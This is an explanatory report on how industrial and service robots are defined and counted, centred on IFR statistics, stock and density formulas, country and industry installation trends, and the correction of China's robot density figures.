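# Robots in the world and their combination with AI: how far automation has spread

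## What a robot is and who counts them

A robot is a program-controlled machine that can do physical work without a person steering every movement. Robots weld car bodies, carry boxes through warehouses, vacuum floors and help surgeons operate. Statisticians know most about factory robots. About five million of them were in use at the end of 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR is the industry body that publishes the yearly *World Robotics* statistics.

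People cite robot totals to show that a country leads in manufacturing, or that advanced AI will soon have plenty of machines to act through. To judge whether a total supports such a claim, readers need to know which machines it includes, whether it covers machines built, sold or in use, and who supplied the figure.

### Which machines qualify

The IFR takes its vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means the ability to perform an intended task based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. Even an arm that repeats one weld all day meets this definition, although it doesn't learn or decide anything in the everyday sense. ISO classifies a manipulator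 that a person controls remotely as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, however sophisticated its hardware.

ISO defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and used for automation in an industrial environment. Müller (2025) explains these terms in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's volume on industrial robots. "Automatically controlled" means that the machine follows a task program rather than an operator's joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that an engineer can change its motions without altering the mechanism. "Multipurpose" means that it can be used for a different application after a physical alteration, such as swapping a welding gun for a gripper. The axes are the directions in which the robot moves, in a line or by rotation. Müller takes the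 definitions of "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" from ISO's 2012 edition because the current edition no longer defines them.

A service robot "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The 2012 edition excluded industrial automation from this definition. The 2021 edition dropped that condition, so the industrial and service classes overlap. The IFR continued to classify robots by what they do, and it counts a machine as a service robot only if it works outside industrial automation. It divides these into consumer robots, which anyone can set up and run, and professional robots, which need a trained operator. Medical robots have formed a separate class since 2021.

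A welding arm is clearly an industrial robot. A computer-controlled milling machine also runs a program along three or more axes, but Müller lists machine tools, along with conveyors, as "other automation gear" that a company installs around a robot. This is presumably because a robot must be "multipurpose", and a milling machine can't stack pallets, whatever tool is fitted. Loading devices can look much alike and still be classified differently. The IFR excludes a loader controlled by the machine tool it serves but counts a loading arm with its own control system, even if the arm serves only that one machine.

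How the IFR counts a warehouse carrier depends on how it navigates and whether it has an arm. The IFR's *World Robotics* volume on service robots counts a wheeled carrier that finds its own route as a professional service robot, even inside a factory. It excludes a carrier that follows markers on the floor, which is classed as a robotic device because it cannot choose its own path. If a carrier has an arm on top, the arm is counted as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. The IFR includes a robot bartender's arm in both sets of figures because it is built like an industrial robot but does a service job, so adding the industrial and service totals counts some hardware twice.

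A robot vacuum is a consumer service robot, while a surgical robot belongs to the medical class. Surgeons may steer a surgical robot by hand throughout an operation, which would normally make it a robotic device, but the IFR still counts it as a robot because the law can prohibit autonomy in an operating theatre.

The standard robot statistics leave out driverless cars and military drones, two of the most obvious places to look for AI acting in the physical world. The reasons have little to do with engineering. ISO lists "person transportation" among the tasks of professional service robots, so a driverless taxi fits its standard. The IFR leaves the taxi out because it assigns it to the car industry, which the federation does not represent. It excludes all military machines on the ground that it promotes the peaceful use of robots. It also generally leaves out flying machines, with exceptions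 for some fully autonomous ones.

Humanoid robots are machines of human-like form meant to work in places built for people, but there is no settled definition of them yet. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision, defines them as having a "body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human", and a note to the entry includes travel on the lower limbs as part of moving. A human-looking torso on wheels would seem not to meet that definition. Those who count humanoids use different criteria for size, legs and use, so their totals differ.

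### Built, shipped, installed, in use

In an imaginary country with one robot maker and no foreign trade, the maker builds 100 robots in 2025. It sends 90 to buyers and keeps 10 in its warehouse. Factories put 80 of the 90 to work before the year ends, and the other 10 are still at a system integrator, a company that builds robots into complete production lines. Production is 100, shipments are 90 and installations are 80. All three numbers are correct, and a newspaper could print any of them as "robots added in 2025".

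Operational stock is the estimated number of robots in use at a given time. Suppose the country had 500 at the end of 2024 and that 30 of them now retire. The stock at the end of 2025 is 500 + 80 − 30 = 550. Nobody goes round the factories to see which 30 have stopped. For every country except Japan, whose robot association makes its own calculation, the IFR assumes that each robot works for exactly twelve years and then disappears:

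Operational stock in year *t* = installations in year *t* + installations in year *t* − 1 + … + installations in year *t* − 11

So the 30 robots that leave the imaginary stock are the 30 that factories installed in 2013. Müller acknowledges that this method is rough. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that real service life might be closer to fifteen years, while the cheap robots of recent years can be expected to last less than five. The formula could therefore understate the number of heavy arms at work and overstate the number of cheap ones.

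The IFR asks suppliers for installations but accepts shipments when a supplier has no better figures. Shipment figures can place a robot in the wrong year if an integrator stores it over the winter, or in the wrong country if a reseller exports it without telling the maker. The wrong country is the more serious error because the stock is a running sum, so the exported robot is counted for twelve years in a country it has left.

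Robot density relates the stock to the size of the workforce:

Robot density = 10,000 × industrial robots in use ÷ manufacturing employees

If the imaginary country has 550 robots and 40,000 manufacturing employees, its density is 10,000 × 550 ÷ 40,000, or 137.5 robots per 10,000 employees. If employment falls to 36,000 and the number of robots stays the same, density rises to about 153. Employment data also arrive late, so the IFR often has to publish densities based on provisional figures and revise them afterwards.

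Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a decimal:

Doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

The imaginary stock grew by 10%, from 500 to 550, so its doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.0953, or 7.3 years. The real factory stock grew by 9% in 2025, which gives a doubling time of 8.0 years. The IFR also reports that the 2025 stock was more than double the number seven years earlier, which takes average growth of more than 10.4% a year. Growth in 2025 was therefore slower than the recent average, and a doubling time computed from a single year's growth will vary from year to year. Installations rose by 11% in 2025 and at that pace would double in 6.6 years, sooner than the stock.

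### Who produces the figures

The IFR has more than 90 members from over 20 countries, including robot makers, national industry associations and research institutes. Most large makers of industrial robots report their installations directly to the IFR, by country, industry and application. Its constitution requires member suppliers and associations to submit data, and the IFR invites other makers to do the same. National associations send their own totals, which the IFR uses to check the makers' reports and fill gaps. The IFR says the resulting data cover nearly all industrial robot suppliers worldwide. The data have some weaknesses; for instance, China's association can by law report only on its own members.

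To keep any single company's sales secret, the IFR discloses no figure based on fewer than four companies. It moves those robots to an "unspecified" class and prints a zero in their original category. A zero for metal-casting robots in a small country can therefore mean that three companies sold some there.

Service robot figures are based on less complete data. The IFR invites more than 900 companies to its survey, and the 2025 sales data come from 238 suppliers, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR release published by LiveNews.co.nz. The IFR does not scale the sample up to the whole industry, so its totals are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the market. It also strongly discourages comparing editions, because the sample changes every year.

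The IFR promotes the robot industry and sells statistics about it. In its invitation to humanoid makers, it promises figures that will help suppliers with marketing, public relations and negotiations with investors and banks. The robot maker FANUC sponsored the cover and editorial of the 2025 industrial volume. On its website, the federation tells visitors that robots save or create jobs. Access to the full database costs 2,500 euros, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026) order sheet.

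None of this shows that the counts are inflated. The IFR doesn't publish individual companies' figures or rankings, so a manufacturer would get little credit for exaggerating its sales. The industry's interest probably has more influence on the choice of headline and on the forecasts, which draw partly on the opinions of leading manufacturers.

Market research firms assemble totals from company reports, interviews and their own estimates of what companies don't disclose, then sell the results to manufacturers and investors. They can publish sooner than the IFR and estimate the size of markets where half the makers don't answer surveys. But outsiders often cannot tell which part of a total was reported and which was estimated. The firms also have an incentive to estimate high, because reports on large, fast-growing markets sell better.

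Companies that own or build robots publish counts of their own fleets. In principle these are the most accurate figures, since a warehouse operator ought to know what it owns. But the company chooses the definition and when to announce the count, and it may include every unit it has ever built or deployed, even those since scrapped. It also has an incentive to publish a flattering figure, because listed companies want to look efficient and start-ups want to raise funding. Such a count describes one fleet by the company's own definition, and it can be combined with other counts only if its date and definition are known.

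### Machines, useful work and AI

Embodied AI, which the industry also calls physical AI, senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. An engineer specifies the positions a traditional factory arm must pass through, whereas in an embodied system a trained model works out the movement from sensor data. One current type, the vision-language-action model, is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a Chinese five-year plan to direct the country's AI research towards physical applications. Embodied AI and robots only partly overlap. The IFR's tables leave out driverless cars, which are embodied AI, but an arm can count as an industrial robot without any AI.

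Three questions therefore need separate answers: how many machines exist, how many of them do useful work, and how many of them AI controls. The IFR reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, were sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use. This sales figure is easily mistaken for a count of humanoids that do useful work or are controlled by AI. The same release describes most current applications as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. A humanoid that sorts parcels while an operator moves its arms is doing useful work, but AI is not doing the sorting. Under ISO's definition, a machine that always worked that way would not be a robot.

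Despite its name, operational stock is calculated from past installations and an assumed lifespan of twelve years, without checking whether the robots still operate. An arm that has stood idle since its production line closed therefore remains in the stock until its twelve years are up. Müller considers a full observation of the robots actually in use unfeasible for the foreseeable future. The standard industrial figures are even less informative about control by AI. The IFR sorts installations by robot type, country, industry and application, and none of those categories separates an arm that replays a stored path from one steered by a neural network.

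## How to count factory robots

Factories worldwide installed a record 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2026*, as cited in Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). That figure comes from suppliers' reports for the year. The IFR calculates the total stock of about five million robots from many years of these reports, and anyone with the yearly figures can repeat the calculation.

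Five countries accounted for 80% of the new robots, and China alone accounted for 59%. The 2025 figures below come from the IFR's September release. The 2024 figures come from Müller's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) and the IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025).

| Country | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
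| China | 295,045 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 34,164 | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 44,453 | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,596 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 26,982 | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 9,100 | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | 8,783 | about 7,800 | −11% |
| Mexico | 5,594 | under 5,200 | −7% |
| France | 4,900 | almost 4,500 | −8% |
| Spain | 5,086 | about 4,300 | −15% |

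The United States moved past Japan into second place mainly because the Japanese market shrank. The US figure of 38,500 robots would still have ranked third in 2024. A country's rank depends heavily on the size of its industry. South Korea, for example, ranks only fourth here but has the most robots per worker, according to the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

### The yearly series

Installations have more than doubled since 2015, and most of the increase came in two bursts, in 2016–2017 and in 2021.

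| Year | Robots installed (thousands) | Running total back from 2025 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 603 | 603 |
| 2024 | 542 | 1,145 |
| 2023 | 541 | 1,686 |
| 2022 | 553 | 2,239 |
| 2021 | 519 | 2,758 |
| 2020 | 379 | 3,137 |
| 2019 | 376 | 3,513 |
| 2018 | 415 | 3,928 |
| 2017 | 393 | 4,321 |
| 2016 | 297 | 4,618 |
| 2015 | 254 | 4,872 |
| 2014 | 221 | 5,093 |
| 2013 | 178 | 5,271 |
| 2012 | 159 | 5,430 |
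| 2011 | 166 | 5,596 |

The figures up to 2015 come from the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), and those for 2022 to 2024 are Müller's totals, rounded. Each figure for 2016 to 2021 is the sum of Müller's totals for Asia, Europe and the Americas, which omits Africa and any robots that the IFR could not assign to a country. These sums are probably 1% to 4% too low, because they fall short by that much in years for which the IFR has also published a full total.

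In 2021 factories installed about 140,000 more robots than in 2020, and Asia accounted for 111,000 of the increase. Annual installations then stayed between roughly 520,000 and 550,000 for four years. Regional installations varied more. In 2023 they fell in Asia but reached a record 92,393 in Europe, because companies there finished delayed projects and cleared a backlog left by supply disruptions. In 2024 installations rose by 5% in Asia but fell by 8% in Europe and 10% in the Americas.

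After a plateau like this, the growth rate depends a lot on the starting year. Installations in 2025 were 11% higher than in 2024, but only 9% higher than the previous record in 2022, an average increase of 2.9% a year. Since 2015, they have grown by an average of 9.0% a year. Robot adoption can therefore appear to be accelerating if measured from 2024, or to have stalled if measured from 2022. The ten-year average is the safest of the three because it covers both bursts of growth and the flat years.

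Some reported growth also comes from better reporting. South Korean installations appeared to rise by 55% in 2015, but several companies had only just begun to supply data, and the IFR put the real increase at 30% to 35%.

### From installations to stock

Müller writes in *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) that the IFR will keep its twelve-year stock formula "until further notice". The sum for the end of 2025 therefore runs from 2014 to 2025 and comes to 5,093,000 robots, the running total in the 2014 row of the table.

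The IFR gives the stock as "5 million", a rise of 9% from 4,663,698, which implies about 5.08 million. The sum here is about 5.09 million, a difference of about 10,000 robots, or 0.2%. The close match is partly luck, because the regional sums for 2016 to 2021 probably leave out some 50,000 robots. Adding them would bring the total to 5.14 million, about 1% too high. Japan's separate calculation of its own stock could account for the excess. The same sum for the end of 2015 comes to 1.72 million, 5% above the IFR's published 1.63 million. Japan made up a larger share of the total then, having bought 44,000 of the world's 120,000 new robots in 2005.

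The stock would be 4.62 million, or 9% lower, with a service life of ten years, and 5.60 million, or 10% higher, with a service life of fifteen.

| Assumed service life | Years added up | Stock at end of 2025 | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2016–2025 | 4.62 million | 8.2% |
| 12 years | 2014–2025 | 5.09 million | 9.1% |
| 15 years | 2011–2025 | 5.60 million | 9.4% |

A plausible change in the assumption adds or removes about half a million robots, nearly a full year's installations, but changes the growth rate by about one percentage point. It is therefore safer to claim that the stock is growing by 8% or 9% a year than that it has passed a particular million. The IFR publishes the stock to the last robot, which is misleading given this uncertainty. Müller's summary gives 4,663,698 for 2024, while the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) to the same edition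 gives 4,663,773.

The evidence on actual service life is thin. The pilot study that suggested fifteen years predates nearly all of China's robots. Tax rules use shorter periods. German companies write off a robot over five years in the car industry and six in mechanical engineering, and American tax law also allows five. Müller thinks these periods probably underestimate working life, because owners can refurbish and revalue robots.

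Adding up twelve years of installations may overstate the stock, because some cheap robots wear out sooner. If one in five of the robots installed between 2014 and 2020 was a cheap model that lasted five years, about 467,000 of the robots in the twelve-year sum would no longer be in use. The stock would then be 4.63 million, almost the same as if every robot lasted ten years. Nobody has published the actual share of these short-lived robots.

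The formula also makes the stock respond slowly, so it can keep rising for years after annual installations stop growing. In 2025 the stock gained the 603,000 robots installed that year and lost only the 178,000 installed in 2013. If factories installed 603,000 robots every year from now on, the stock would keep growing until 2036 and then level off at 12 × 603,000, or 7.2 million.

### Which industries buy the robots

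Car makers used to be the largest customers. In 2015 they bought 97,500 robots, 38% of the world total, while electronics manufacturers bought 25%, according to the IFR. By 2024 electronics manufacturers were slightly ahead, with 128,899 robots to the car makers' 126,088, according to Müller's breakdown. Each group had just under a quarter of the market. Metal and machinery companies installed 88,777, three times as many as in 2015, while plastics and chemicals companies installed 26,491 and food and drink companies 20,792.

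Car makers' robot purchases grew by 29% in those nine years, while the market as a whole more than doubled. Müller links their weak demand for robots in 2024 to electric cars, because the industry had invested heavily in switching from combustion engines and lower demand for battery models then reduced the need for new capacity.

Year-to-year changes in this breakdown can be misleading, because suppliers often don't know or don't report who the customer is. In 2024 the industry was unknown for 73,277 robots, 14% of the total, down from 91,281 in 2023. World installations rose by only 774 in the same year, so the gain of about 18,800 robots across the industries Müller lists was nearly matched by a fall of about 18,000 in the unspecified class. Some of the apparent growth in metal and machinery (16%) and in food (42%) may just be better labelling.

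### China's rise

In 2011 China installed about as many robots as the United States, Japan, Germany or South Korea, according to bne IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year*, which draws on the research site Our World in Data. By 2023 China's annual installations had grown twelvefold, to 276,000. Wübbeke (2026) reports in *Industrial robot installations* that 2024 was the fourth year in a row in which China installed more than half of the world's new robots.

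The IFR's leaders give much of the credit to the Chinese government. Its president, Jane Heffner, who is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, said that China's success in modernising its industry "is based on its national robotics strategy", begun ten years ago, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The current version of the strategy, part of the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, steers AI research towards physical uses and calls for technological self-reliance and the modernisation of traditional industries. In Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026), the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, also mentioned the strategy, along with companies' readiness to adopt robots quickly and a large, increasingly diverse home market.

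The dates fit Bieller's longer list better than Heffner's single cause. China became the largest robot market in 2013, before the strategy existed, and its purchases grew by about 36% a year between 2010 and 2015, according to the IFR. From 2015 to 2025 they grew by about 18% a year. The strategy may well have sustained growth in an already large market, but it can't have started the rise. China also had an enormous manufacturing sector with few robots. Its car industry employed about 3.5 million people in 2014 and built around 30% of the world's cars in 2015, with about a third as many robots per worker as the American or German industry. The IFR also cites China's ageing population, which leaves factories short of workers.

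In Britain, a generous tax deduction for investment that ended in early 2023 helped raise robot installations to a record 3,800 that year. Installations fell by 35% in 2024, and the IFR calls the record a one-off peak. Companies had apparently bought robots early to get the deduction. Early buying can't explain China's growth, which has lasted far too long.

The effect of a policy of self-reliance should be easiest to see in who makes the robots. Chinese suppliers had 25% of their home market in 2013 and 29% in 2015, by the IFR's figures. Their share hardly moved in the strategy's first years and was 30% in 2020, by a later IFR count. It then rose to 47% in 2023, according to China Daily, and 57% in 2024, when they outsold foreign suppliers for the first time. In 2025 it slipped to 55%. Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 robots that year, 15% more than in 2024, but foreign suppliers' sales in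 China grew by 27%. These shares are based on the supplier's nationality, and the IFR's 2015 figures counted robots that international companies built in China as foreign, so the share of robots made in China could be a good deal higher.

Chinese makers are strongest outside the car industry. In 2024 they supplied 85% of the robots that Chinese metal and machinery companies installed and 59% of those in electronics, according to the IFR. They also supplied 80% of those in food and drink and all of those in textiles, leather and clothing, according to the IFR's release on China (IFR 2025). Popa reports that food installations fell by 37% in 2025 and textile installations by 92%, which probably explains part of Chinese makers' lost share.

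Before that decline, the IFR had presented food and textiles as new markets that Chinese suppliers had opened up. In 2024, food companies bought 8,900 robots, up 86%, and textile companies installed 5,700, up 29%. With numbers this small, one large project or a change in how a supplier classifies its customers can make sales appear to boom and then collapse. Neither year's figures are good evidence that robots are spreading into new kinds of work.

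Long-standing customers accounted for the growth in 2025. Xinhua reports the IFR's figures for the three largest. The increases are calculated from the growth rates and, for electronics, from the 83,000 robots installed in 2024.

| Industry in China | Installed in 2025 | Growth | Increase in robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | 16% | about 13,000 |
| Automotive | 78,900 | 38% | about 22,000 |
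| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | 44% | about 24,000 |

Together these industries installed about 59,000 more robots in 2025 than in 2024, which accounts for China's whole increase. All other Chinese customers combined installed about 100,000 in each year.

### Growth without China

Japan installed 36,219 robots in 2025, barely more than the 35,023 it installed in 2015 and fewer than the 44,000 it installed in 2005. The IFR expects slight growth there but no major recovery soon. These figures measure demand from Japanese factories, not sales by Japan's robot makers, who sell much of their output abroad. The United States, for example, imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe.

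Installations in the European Union fell by 11%, with declines in all four of the largest markets, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. EU car makers had already cut back in 2024, when they installed 30,650 robots, 5% fewer than in 2023, and six of the ten largest vehicle-producing countries had double-digit losses, according to the IFR's *EU´s Auto Sector Sees Sharp Drop in Robot Adoption*. Müller also blames high costs and overregulation, as one would expect from an industry body. Part of the decline is a return to normal after the backlog year of 2023. Germany still installed just under 25,000 robots, well above the 20,105 of 2015.

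Growth elsewhere was small in absolute terms. India's installations have risen by 27% a year since 2020 but still make up less than 2% of the world total. Brazil's rose by 38% to almost 4,300, because its car industry more than tripled its purchases. The IFR thinks this was probably due to Chinese car manufacturers investing in Brazil.

Subtracting China from the world totals gives the following:

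| | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Average yearly growth, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 253,748 | 542,076 | 603,000 | 11% | 9.0% |
| China | 68,556 | 295,045 | 354,000 | 20% | 17.8% |
| World without China | 185,192 | 247,031 | 249,000 | 0.8% | 3.0% |

China accounted for about 97% of the world's increase in annual robot installations in 2025. Installations in the rest of the world rose by about 2,000, though the true number could be between 1,000 and 3,000 because the 2025 figures are rounded to the nearest thousand. They remained well below the 2023 level of about 265,000. At ten-year average growth rates, annual installations double every 4.2 years in China and every 23 years elsewhere, so the worldwide doubling time of 8.0 years doesn't describe either.

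The stock of robots outside China is still growing, but more slowly than the world stock, which grew 9%. It stood at 2.64 million at the end of 2024. In 2025 it gained 249,000 robots and, under the twelve-year rule, lost the robots installed in the same countries in 2013. There were at least 120,000 of these if China installed fewer robots in 2013 than the 57,096 it installed in 2014. The stock outside China therefore grew by less than 5%, compared with roughly 15% to 17% in China.

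## How to judge how deeply robots have spread through industry

China had about 2.03 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan, which came second. But China also has far more factory workers than Japan, so the totals alone can't show which country's industry is more automated. Judging that requires comparing the number of robots with the number of workers, the number of firms and the work that factories need done.

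### Robots per worker

The usual measure is robot density, given here as robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The 2025 figures below come from a November 2026 IFR release, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The 2024 figures come from the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* (April 2026).

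| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | −13% |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 | +7% |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | +4% |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | +1% |
| Sweden | 377 | 392 | +4% |
| Denmark | 329 | 352 | +7% |
| United States | 307 | 323 | +5% |
| China | 166 | 193 | +16% |
| European Union | 231 | 240 | +4% |
| North America | 204 | 214 | +5% |
| Asia | 131 | 144 | +10% |
| World | 132 | 152 | +15% |

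South Korea has one robot for every nine manufacturing employees, Germany one for every 21, and the world as a whole one for every 66. Singapore ranks second partly because it has few manufacturing workers, so a modest number of robots gives it a high ratio.

Two of the changes in the table look wrong. South Korea's density fell by 13%, and neither Interempresas nor Evertiq explains why. The country had about 392,000 robots at the end of 2024, which at a density of 1,220 implies 3.21 million manufacturing employees. With the same number of employees, a density of 1,066 would mean only 342,000 robots. South Korea installed 30,000 robots in 2025, so about 80,000 would have had to leave the stock that year, nearly half of the worldwide total of 178,000.

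The 2024 figure is more likely to be wrong. South Korea's density was 1,012 in 2023, according to the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), so the 2024 figure implies a rise of 21% in one year. The 30,600 robots installed that year could have raised the stock by 9% at most. If the 2024 figure is ignored, density rose from 1,012 in 2023 to 1,066 in 2025, or 2.6% a year, which is believable for a country whose installations have been flat since 2019. The IFR probably used an employment figure for 2024 that was too low and has since replaced it.

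The world average also rose oddly fast. It grew by 15%, more than the average for Asia, the European Union or North America, although the world's stock of robots grew by only 9%. Dividing the stock by the density gives about 353 million manufacturing employees in 2024 and 334 million in 2025. A loss of 19 million jobs in a year is hard to believe, so the employment data have probably changed between editions here too. Growth rates that the IFR calculates within a single edition are safer to use. According to these, density rose between 2020 and 2025 by about 35% in the European Union, 24% in North America, 47% in Asia and 147% in China.

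### How many factory workers does China have?

The largest error of this kind concerned China. In *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022), the IFR put China's density for 2021 at 322, ahead of the United States. In November 2024 it put the density for 2023 at 470, "surpassing Germany and Japan", which had 429 and 419. In April 2026 it cut its figure for China's 2024 density to 166, ranking the country 22nd in the world.

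The density formula can be turned round to recover the workforce behind each figure:

Manufacturing employees = 10,000 × industrial robots in use ÷ robot density

China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023. At a density of 470 robots per 10,000 employees, that implies 37 million employees. Takayuki Ito, the IFR's president at the time, also referred to "a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people" in *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density IFR reports*. For 2024, Müller's 2025 volume originally gave China a density of 567, which implies 35.8 million employees for 2.03 million robots. The revised density of 166 implies 122 million. Both calculations use the same number of robots, so the IFR had more than tripled its workforce figure.

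*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, had already traced the error to a line in China's statistical yearbook, which gives 35,778,000 manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units" for 2023. This category, which the post calls a relic of the command economy, leaves out private companies and rural ones. The number almost exactly matches the workforce implied by the 567 figure, which makes the explanation very convincing. The same check found nothing strange elsewhere. The IFR's figures imply 12.9 million manufacturing employees in the United States, in line with official American statistics, and 10.1 million in Japan, against an OECD figure of about 10.5 million.

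China's economic census for 2023 counted 105 million manufacturing employees across all types of employer, and another 18 million self-employed manufacturing workers. The density for 2024 depends on which of these people one includes:

| Workers counted | Number | China's density in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban non-private units only | 35.8 million | 567 |
| All employers | 105 million | 193 |
| All employers, plus the self-employed | 123 million | 165 |

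The IFR says that it now uses the economic census, and its 166 fits the last row. It must have counted the self-employed, because the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) gives only 114.3 million people employed by all industrial companies, including those outside manufacturing. The blogger's own estimate of 167 is close to the IFR's 166 only by coincidence, because the blogger divided the smaller robot stock of 2023 by the 105 million employees, without the self-employed.

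Whether to count the self-employed is debatable, since they are unlikely to buy industrial robots, but China's robot density is lower than Germany's either way. For China to have matched Germany's density of 449 in 2024, its 2.03 million robots would have had to be spread over no more than 45 million workers. Matching the American figure of 307 would have required no more than 66 million. Both limits are far below the 105 million workers that the census counted in firms alone.

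So China had not overtaken Germany or the United States in robots per worker. The revised series implies a Chinese density of about 142 for 2023, less than half the American 295. For 2020 it implies about 78, compared with 246 in the old series, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robot Density Nearly Doubled Globally in the Past 5 Years*. Reports based on IFR figures published before April 2026 will still show the old ranking. The old world averages are also wrong. The IFR cut its 2024 average from 177 to 132, and China accounts for about 86 million of the 90 million workers that the revision added worldwide.

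China's robot density more than doubled between 2020 and 2024 in both the original and corrected series. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, expects China to "advance quickly" in the ranking (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). If every country kept up its 2025 growth rate, China would pass the United States in about five years and Germany in about eight. It will probably take longer, because the robots from China's boom years will soon start to drop out of the stock.

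### Robots per firm

Robot density is an average, so it doesn't show how evenly robots are spread across factories. Suppose two countries each have 100 factories, 100 workers per factory and 200 robots. In one, every factory has two robots. In the other, two car plants have 100 robots each and the other 98 factories have none. Both countries have a density of 200 robots per 10,000 workers, and telling them apart requires surveying the firms.

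In the United States, the Census Bureau measures how many firms use robots through its Annual Business Survey, which covers firms in all parts of the economy with at least one paid employee. The 2023 survey found that 1.3% of firms used robots in 2022, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter essay by thebodyproblem, while 13% used specialised equipment and 32% used specialised software. The results cover 4.9 million firms, so about 64,000 of them used robots. If those firms owned all of the roughly 392,000 industrial robots in the country in 2024, they would have had six each on average.

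That 1.3% is easy to misread because most American firms are small and don't make anything. Law offices and hairdressers, for example, have little use for a robot arm. The share is higher where there is physical work to automate. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2024), which runs the survey with the Census Bureau, estimated from the 2022 round, with data for 2021, that in 13 industry subsectors at least 5% of companies used autonomous systems and robotics. This is a generous measure because it counts companies that used the technology "a little". The Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) reports that manufacturing was the leading user of robotics in the 2018 round.

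Larger firms are much more likely to have robots. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found in 2018 that 25% of large enterprises used industrial or service robots, compared with 12% of medium-sized and 5% of small ones. The overall share was 7%, but this can't be compared with the American 1.3%, since Eurostat surveyed only enterprises with at least ten people.

Firms that use robots tend to be large, so a small share of firms can employ a large share of workers. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) uses the survey's 2019 round to estimate that about 30% of American workers are potentially exposed to advanced technologies that firms use for automation, with a much higher share in manufacturing. This estimate covers AI, software, cloud computing and dedicated equipment as well as robots, so the share for robots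 alone must be lower.

Spending is another way to measure how far robots have spread. American businesses spent $12.96 billion on robotic equipment in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Capital Expenditures in Robotic Equipment totaled $12,960 million in 2022* (2024). That was 1.1% of their equipment spending and not significantly different from the 2021 figure.

The Census Bureau has also begun to ask factories directly how many robots they have in operation, how many they bought that year and how much they spent. Its *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* describes these questions, which the Bureau first asked in a survey for 2018 and repeated in the economic census for 2022. The IFR's stock formula doesn't use such direct counts, which could in principle show whether American robots really last twelve years. The Bureau still labels the results experimental, and two years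 of data from one country can't correct the world total.

### Why robots cluster in a few industries

American car makers and their suppliers installed 13,500 robots in 2025, more than a third of the national total, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). The food, metal and machinery, and electronics industries followed with about 3,000 each. The car industry's share was higher in India (45%), Canada (47%) and Mexico (63%) in 2024, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025). China's purchases are more evenly divided among electronics, cars, and metal and machinery.

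The cost of putting a robot to work explains most of this. Besides buying the arm, a company pays a system integrator to design a gripper, install the fences and sensors that keep people safe, arrange for parts to arrive in the right position, and write the program. Suppose the arm costs $50,000, the integration costs another $100,000, and the robot saves 40 cents on every part it handles. It has to handle 375,000 parts to pay for itself. A car supplier that makes 300,000 brackets a year would reach that number in 15 months, but a workshop that makes 20,000 parts a year would need almost 19 years, which is much longer than the IFR keeps a robot in its stock figures.

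Product variety is a second obstacle. A person can switch to the next job after a few minutes of instruction, but a robot may need an adapted gripper and a new program. Suppose these cost $2,000 in total for each new part. If the robot saves 40 cents a part, the factory must make at least 5,000 of that part to recover the cost. A phone factory easily makes that many, but a workshop that takes orders for 200 parts at a time will reach that number only if the same order keeps coming back, however busy it is.

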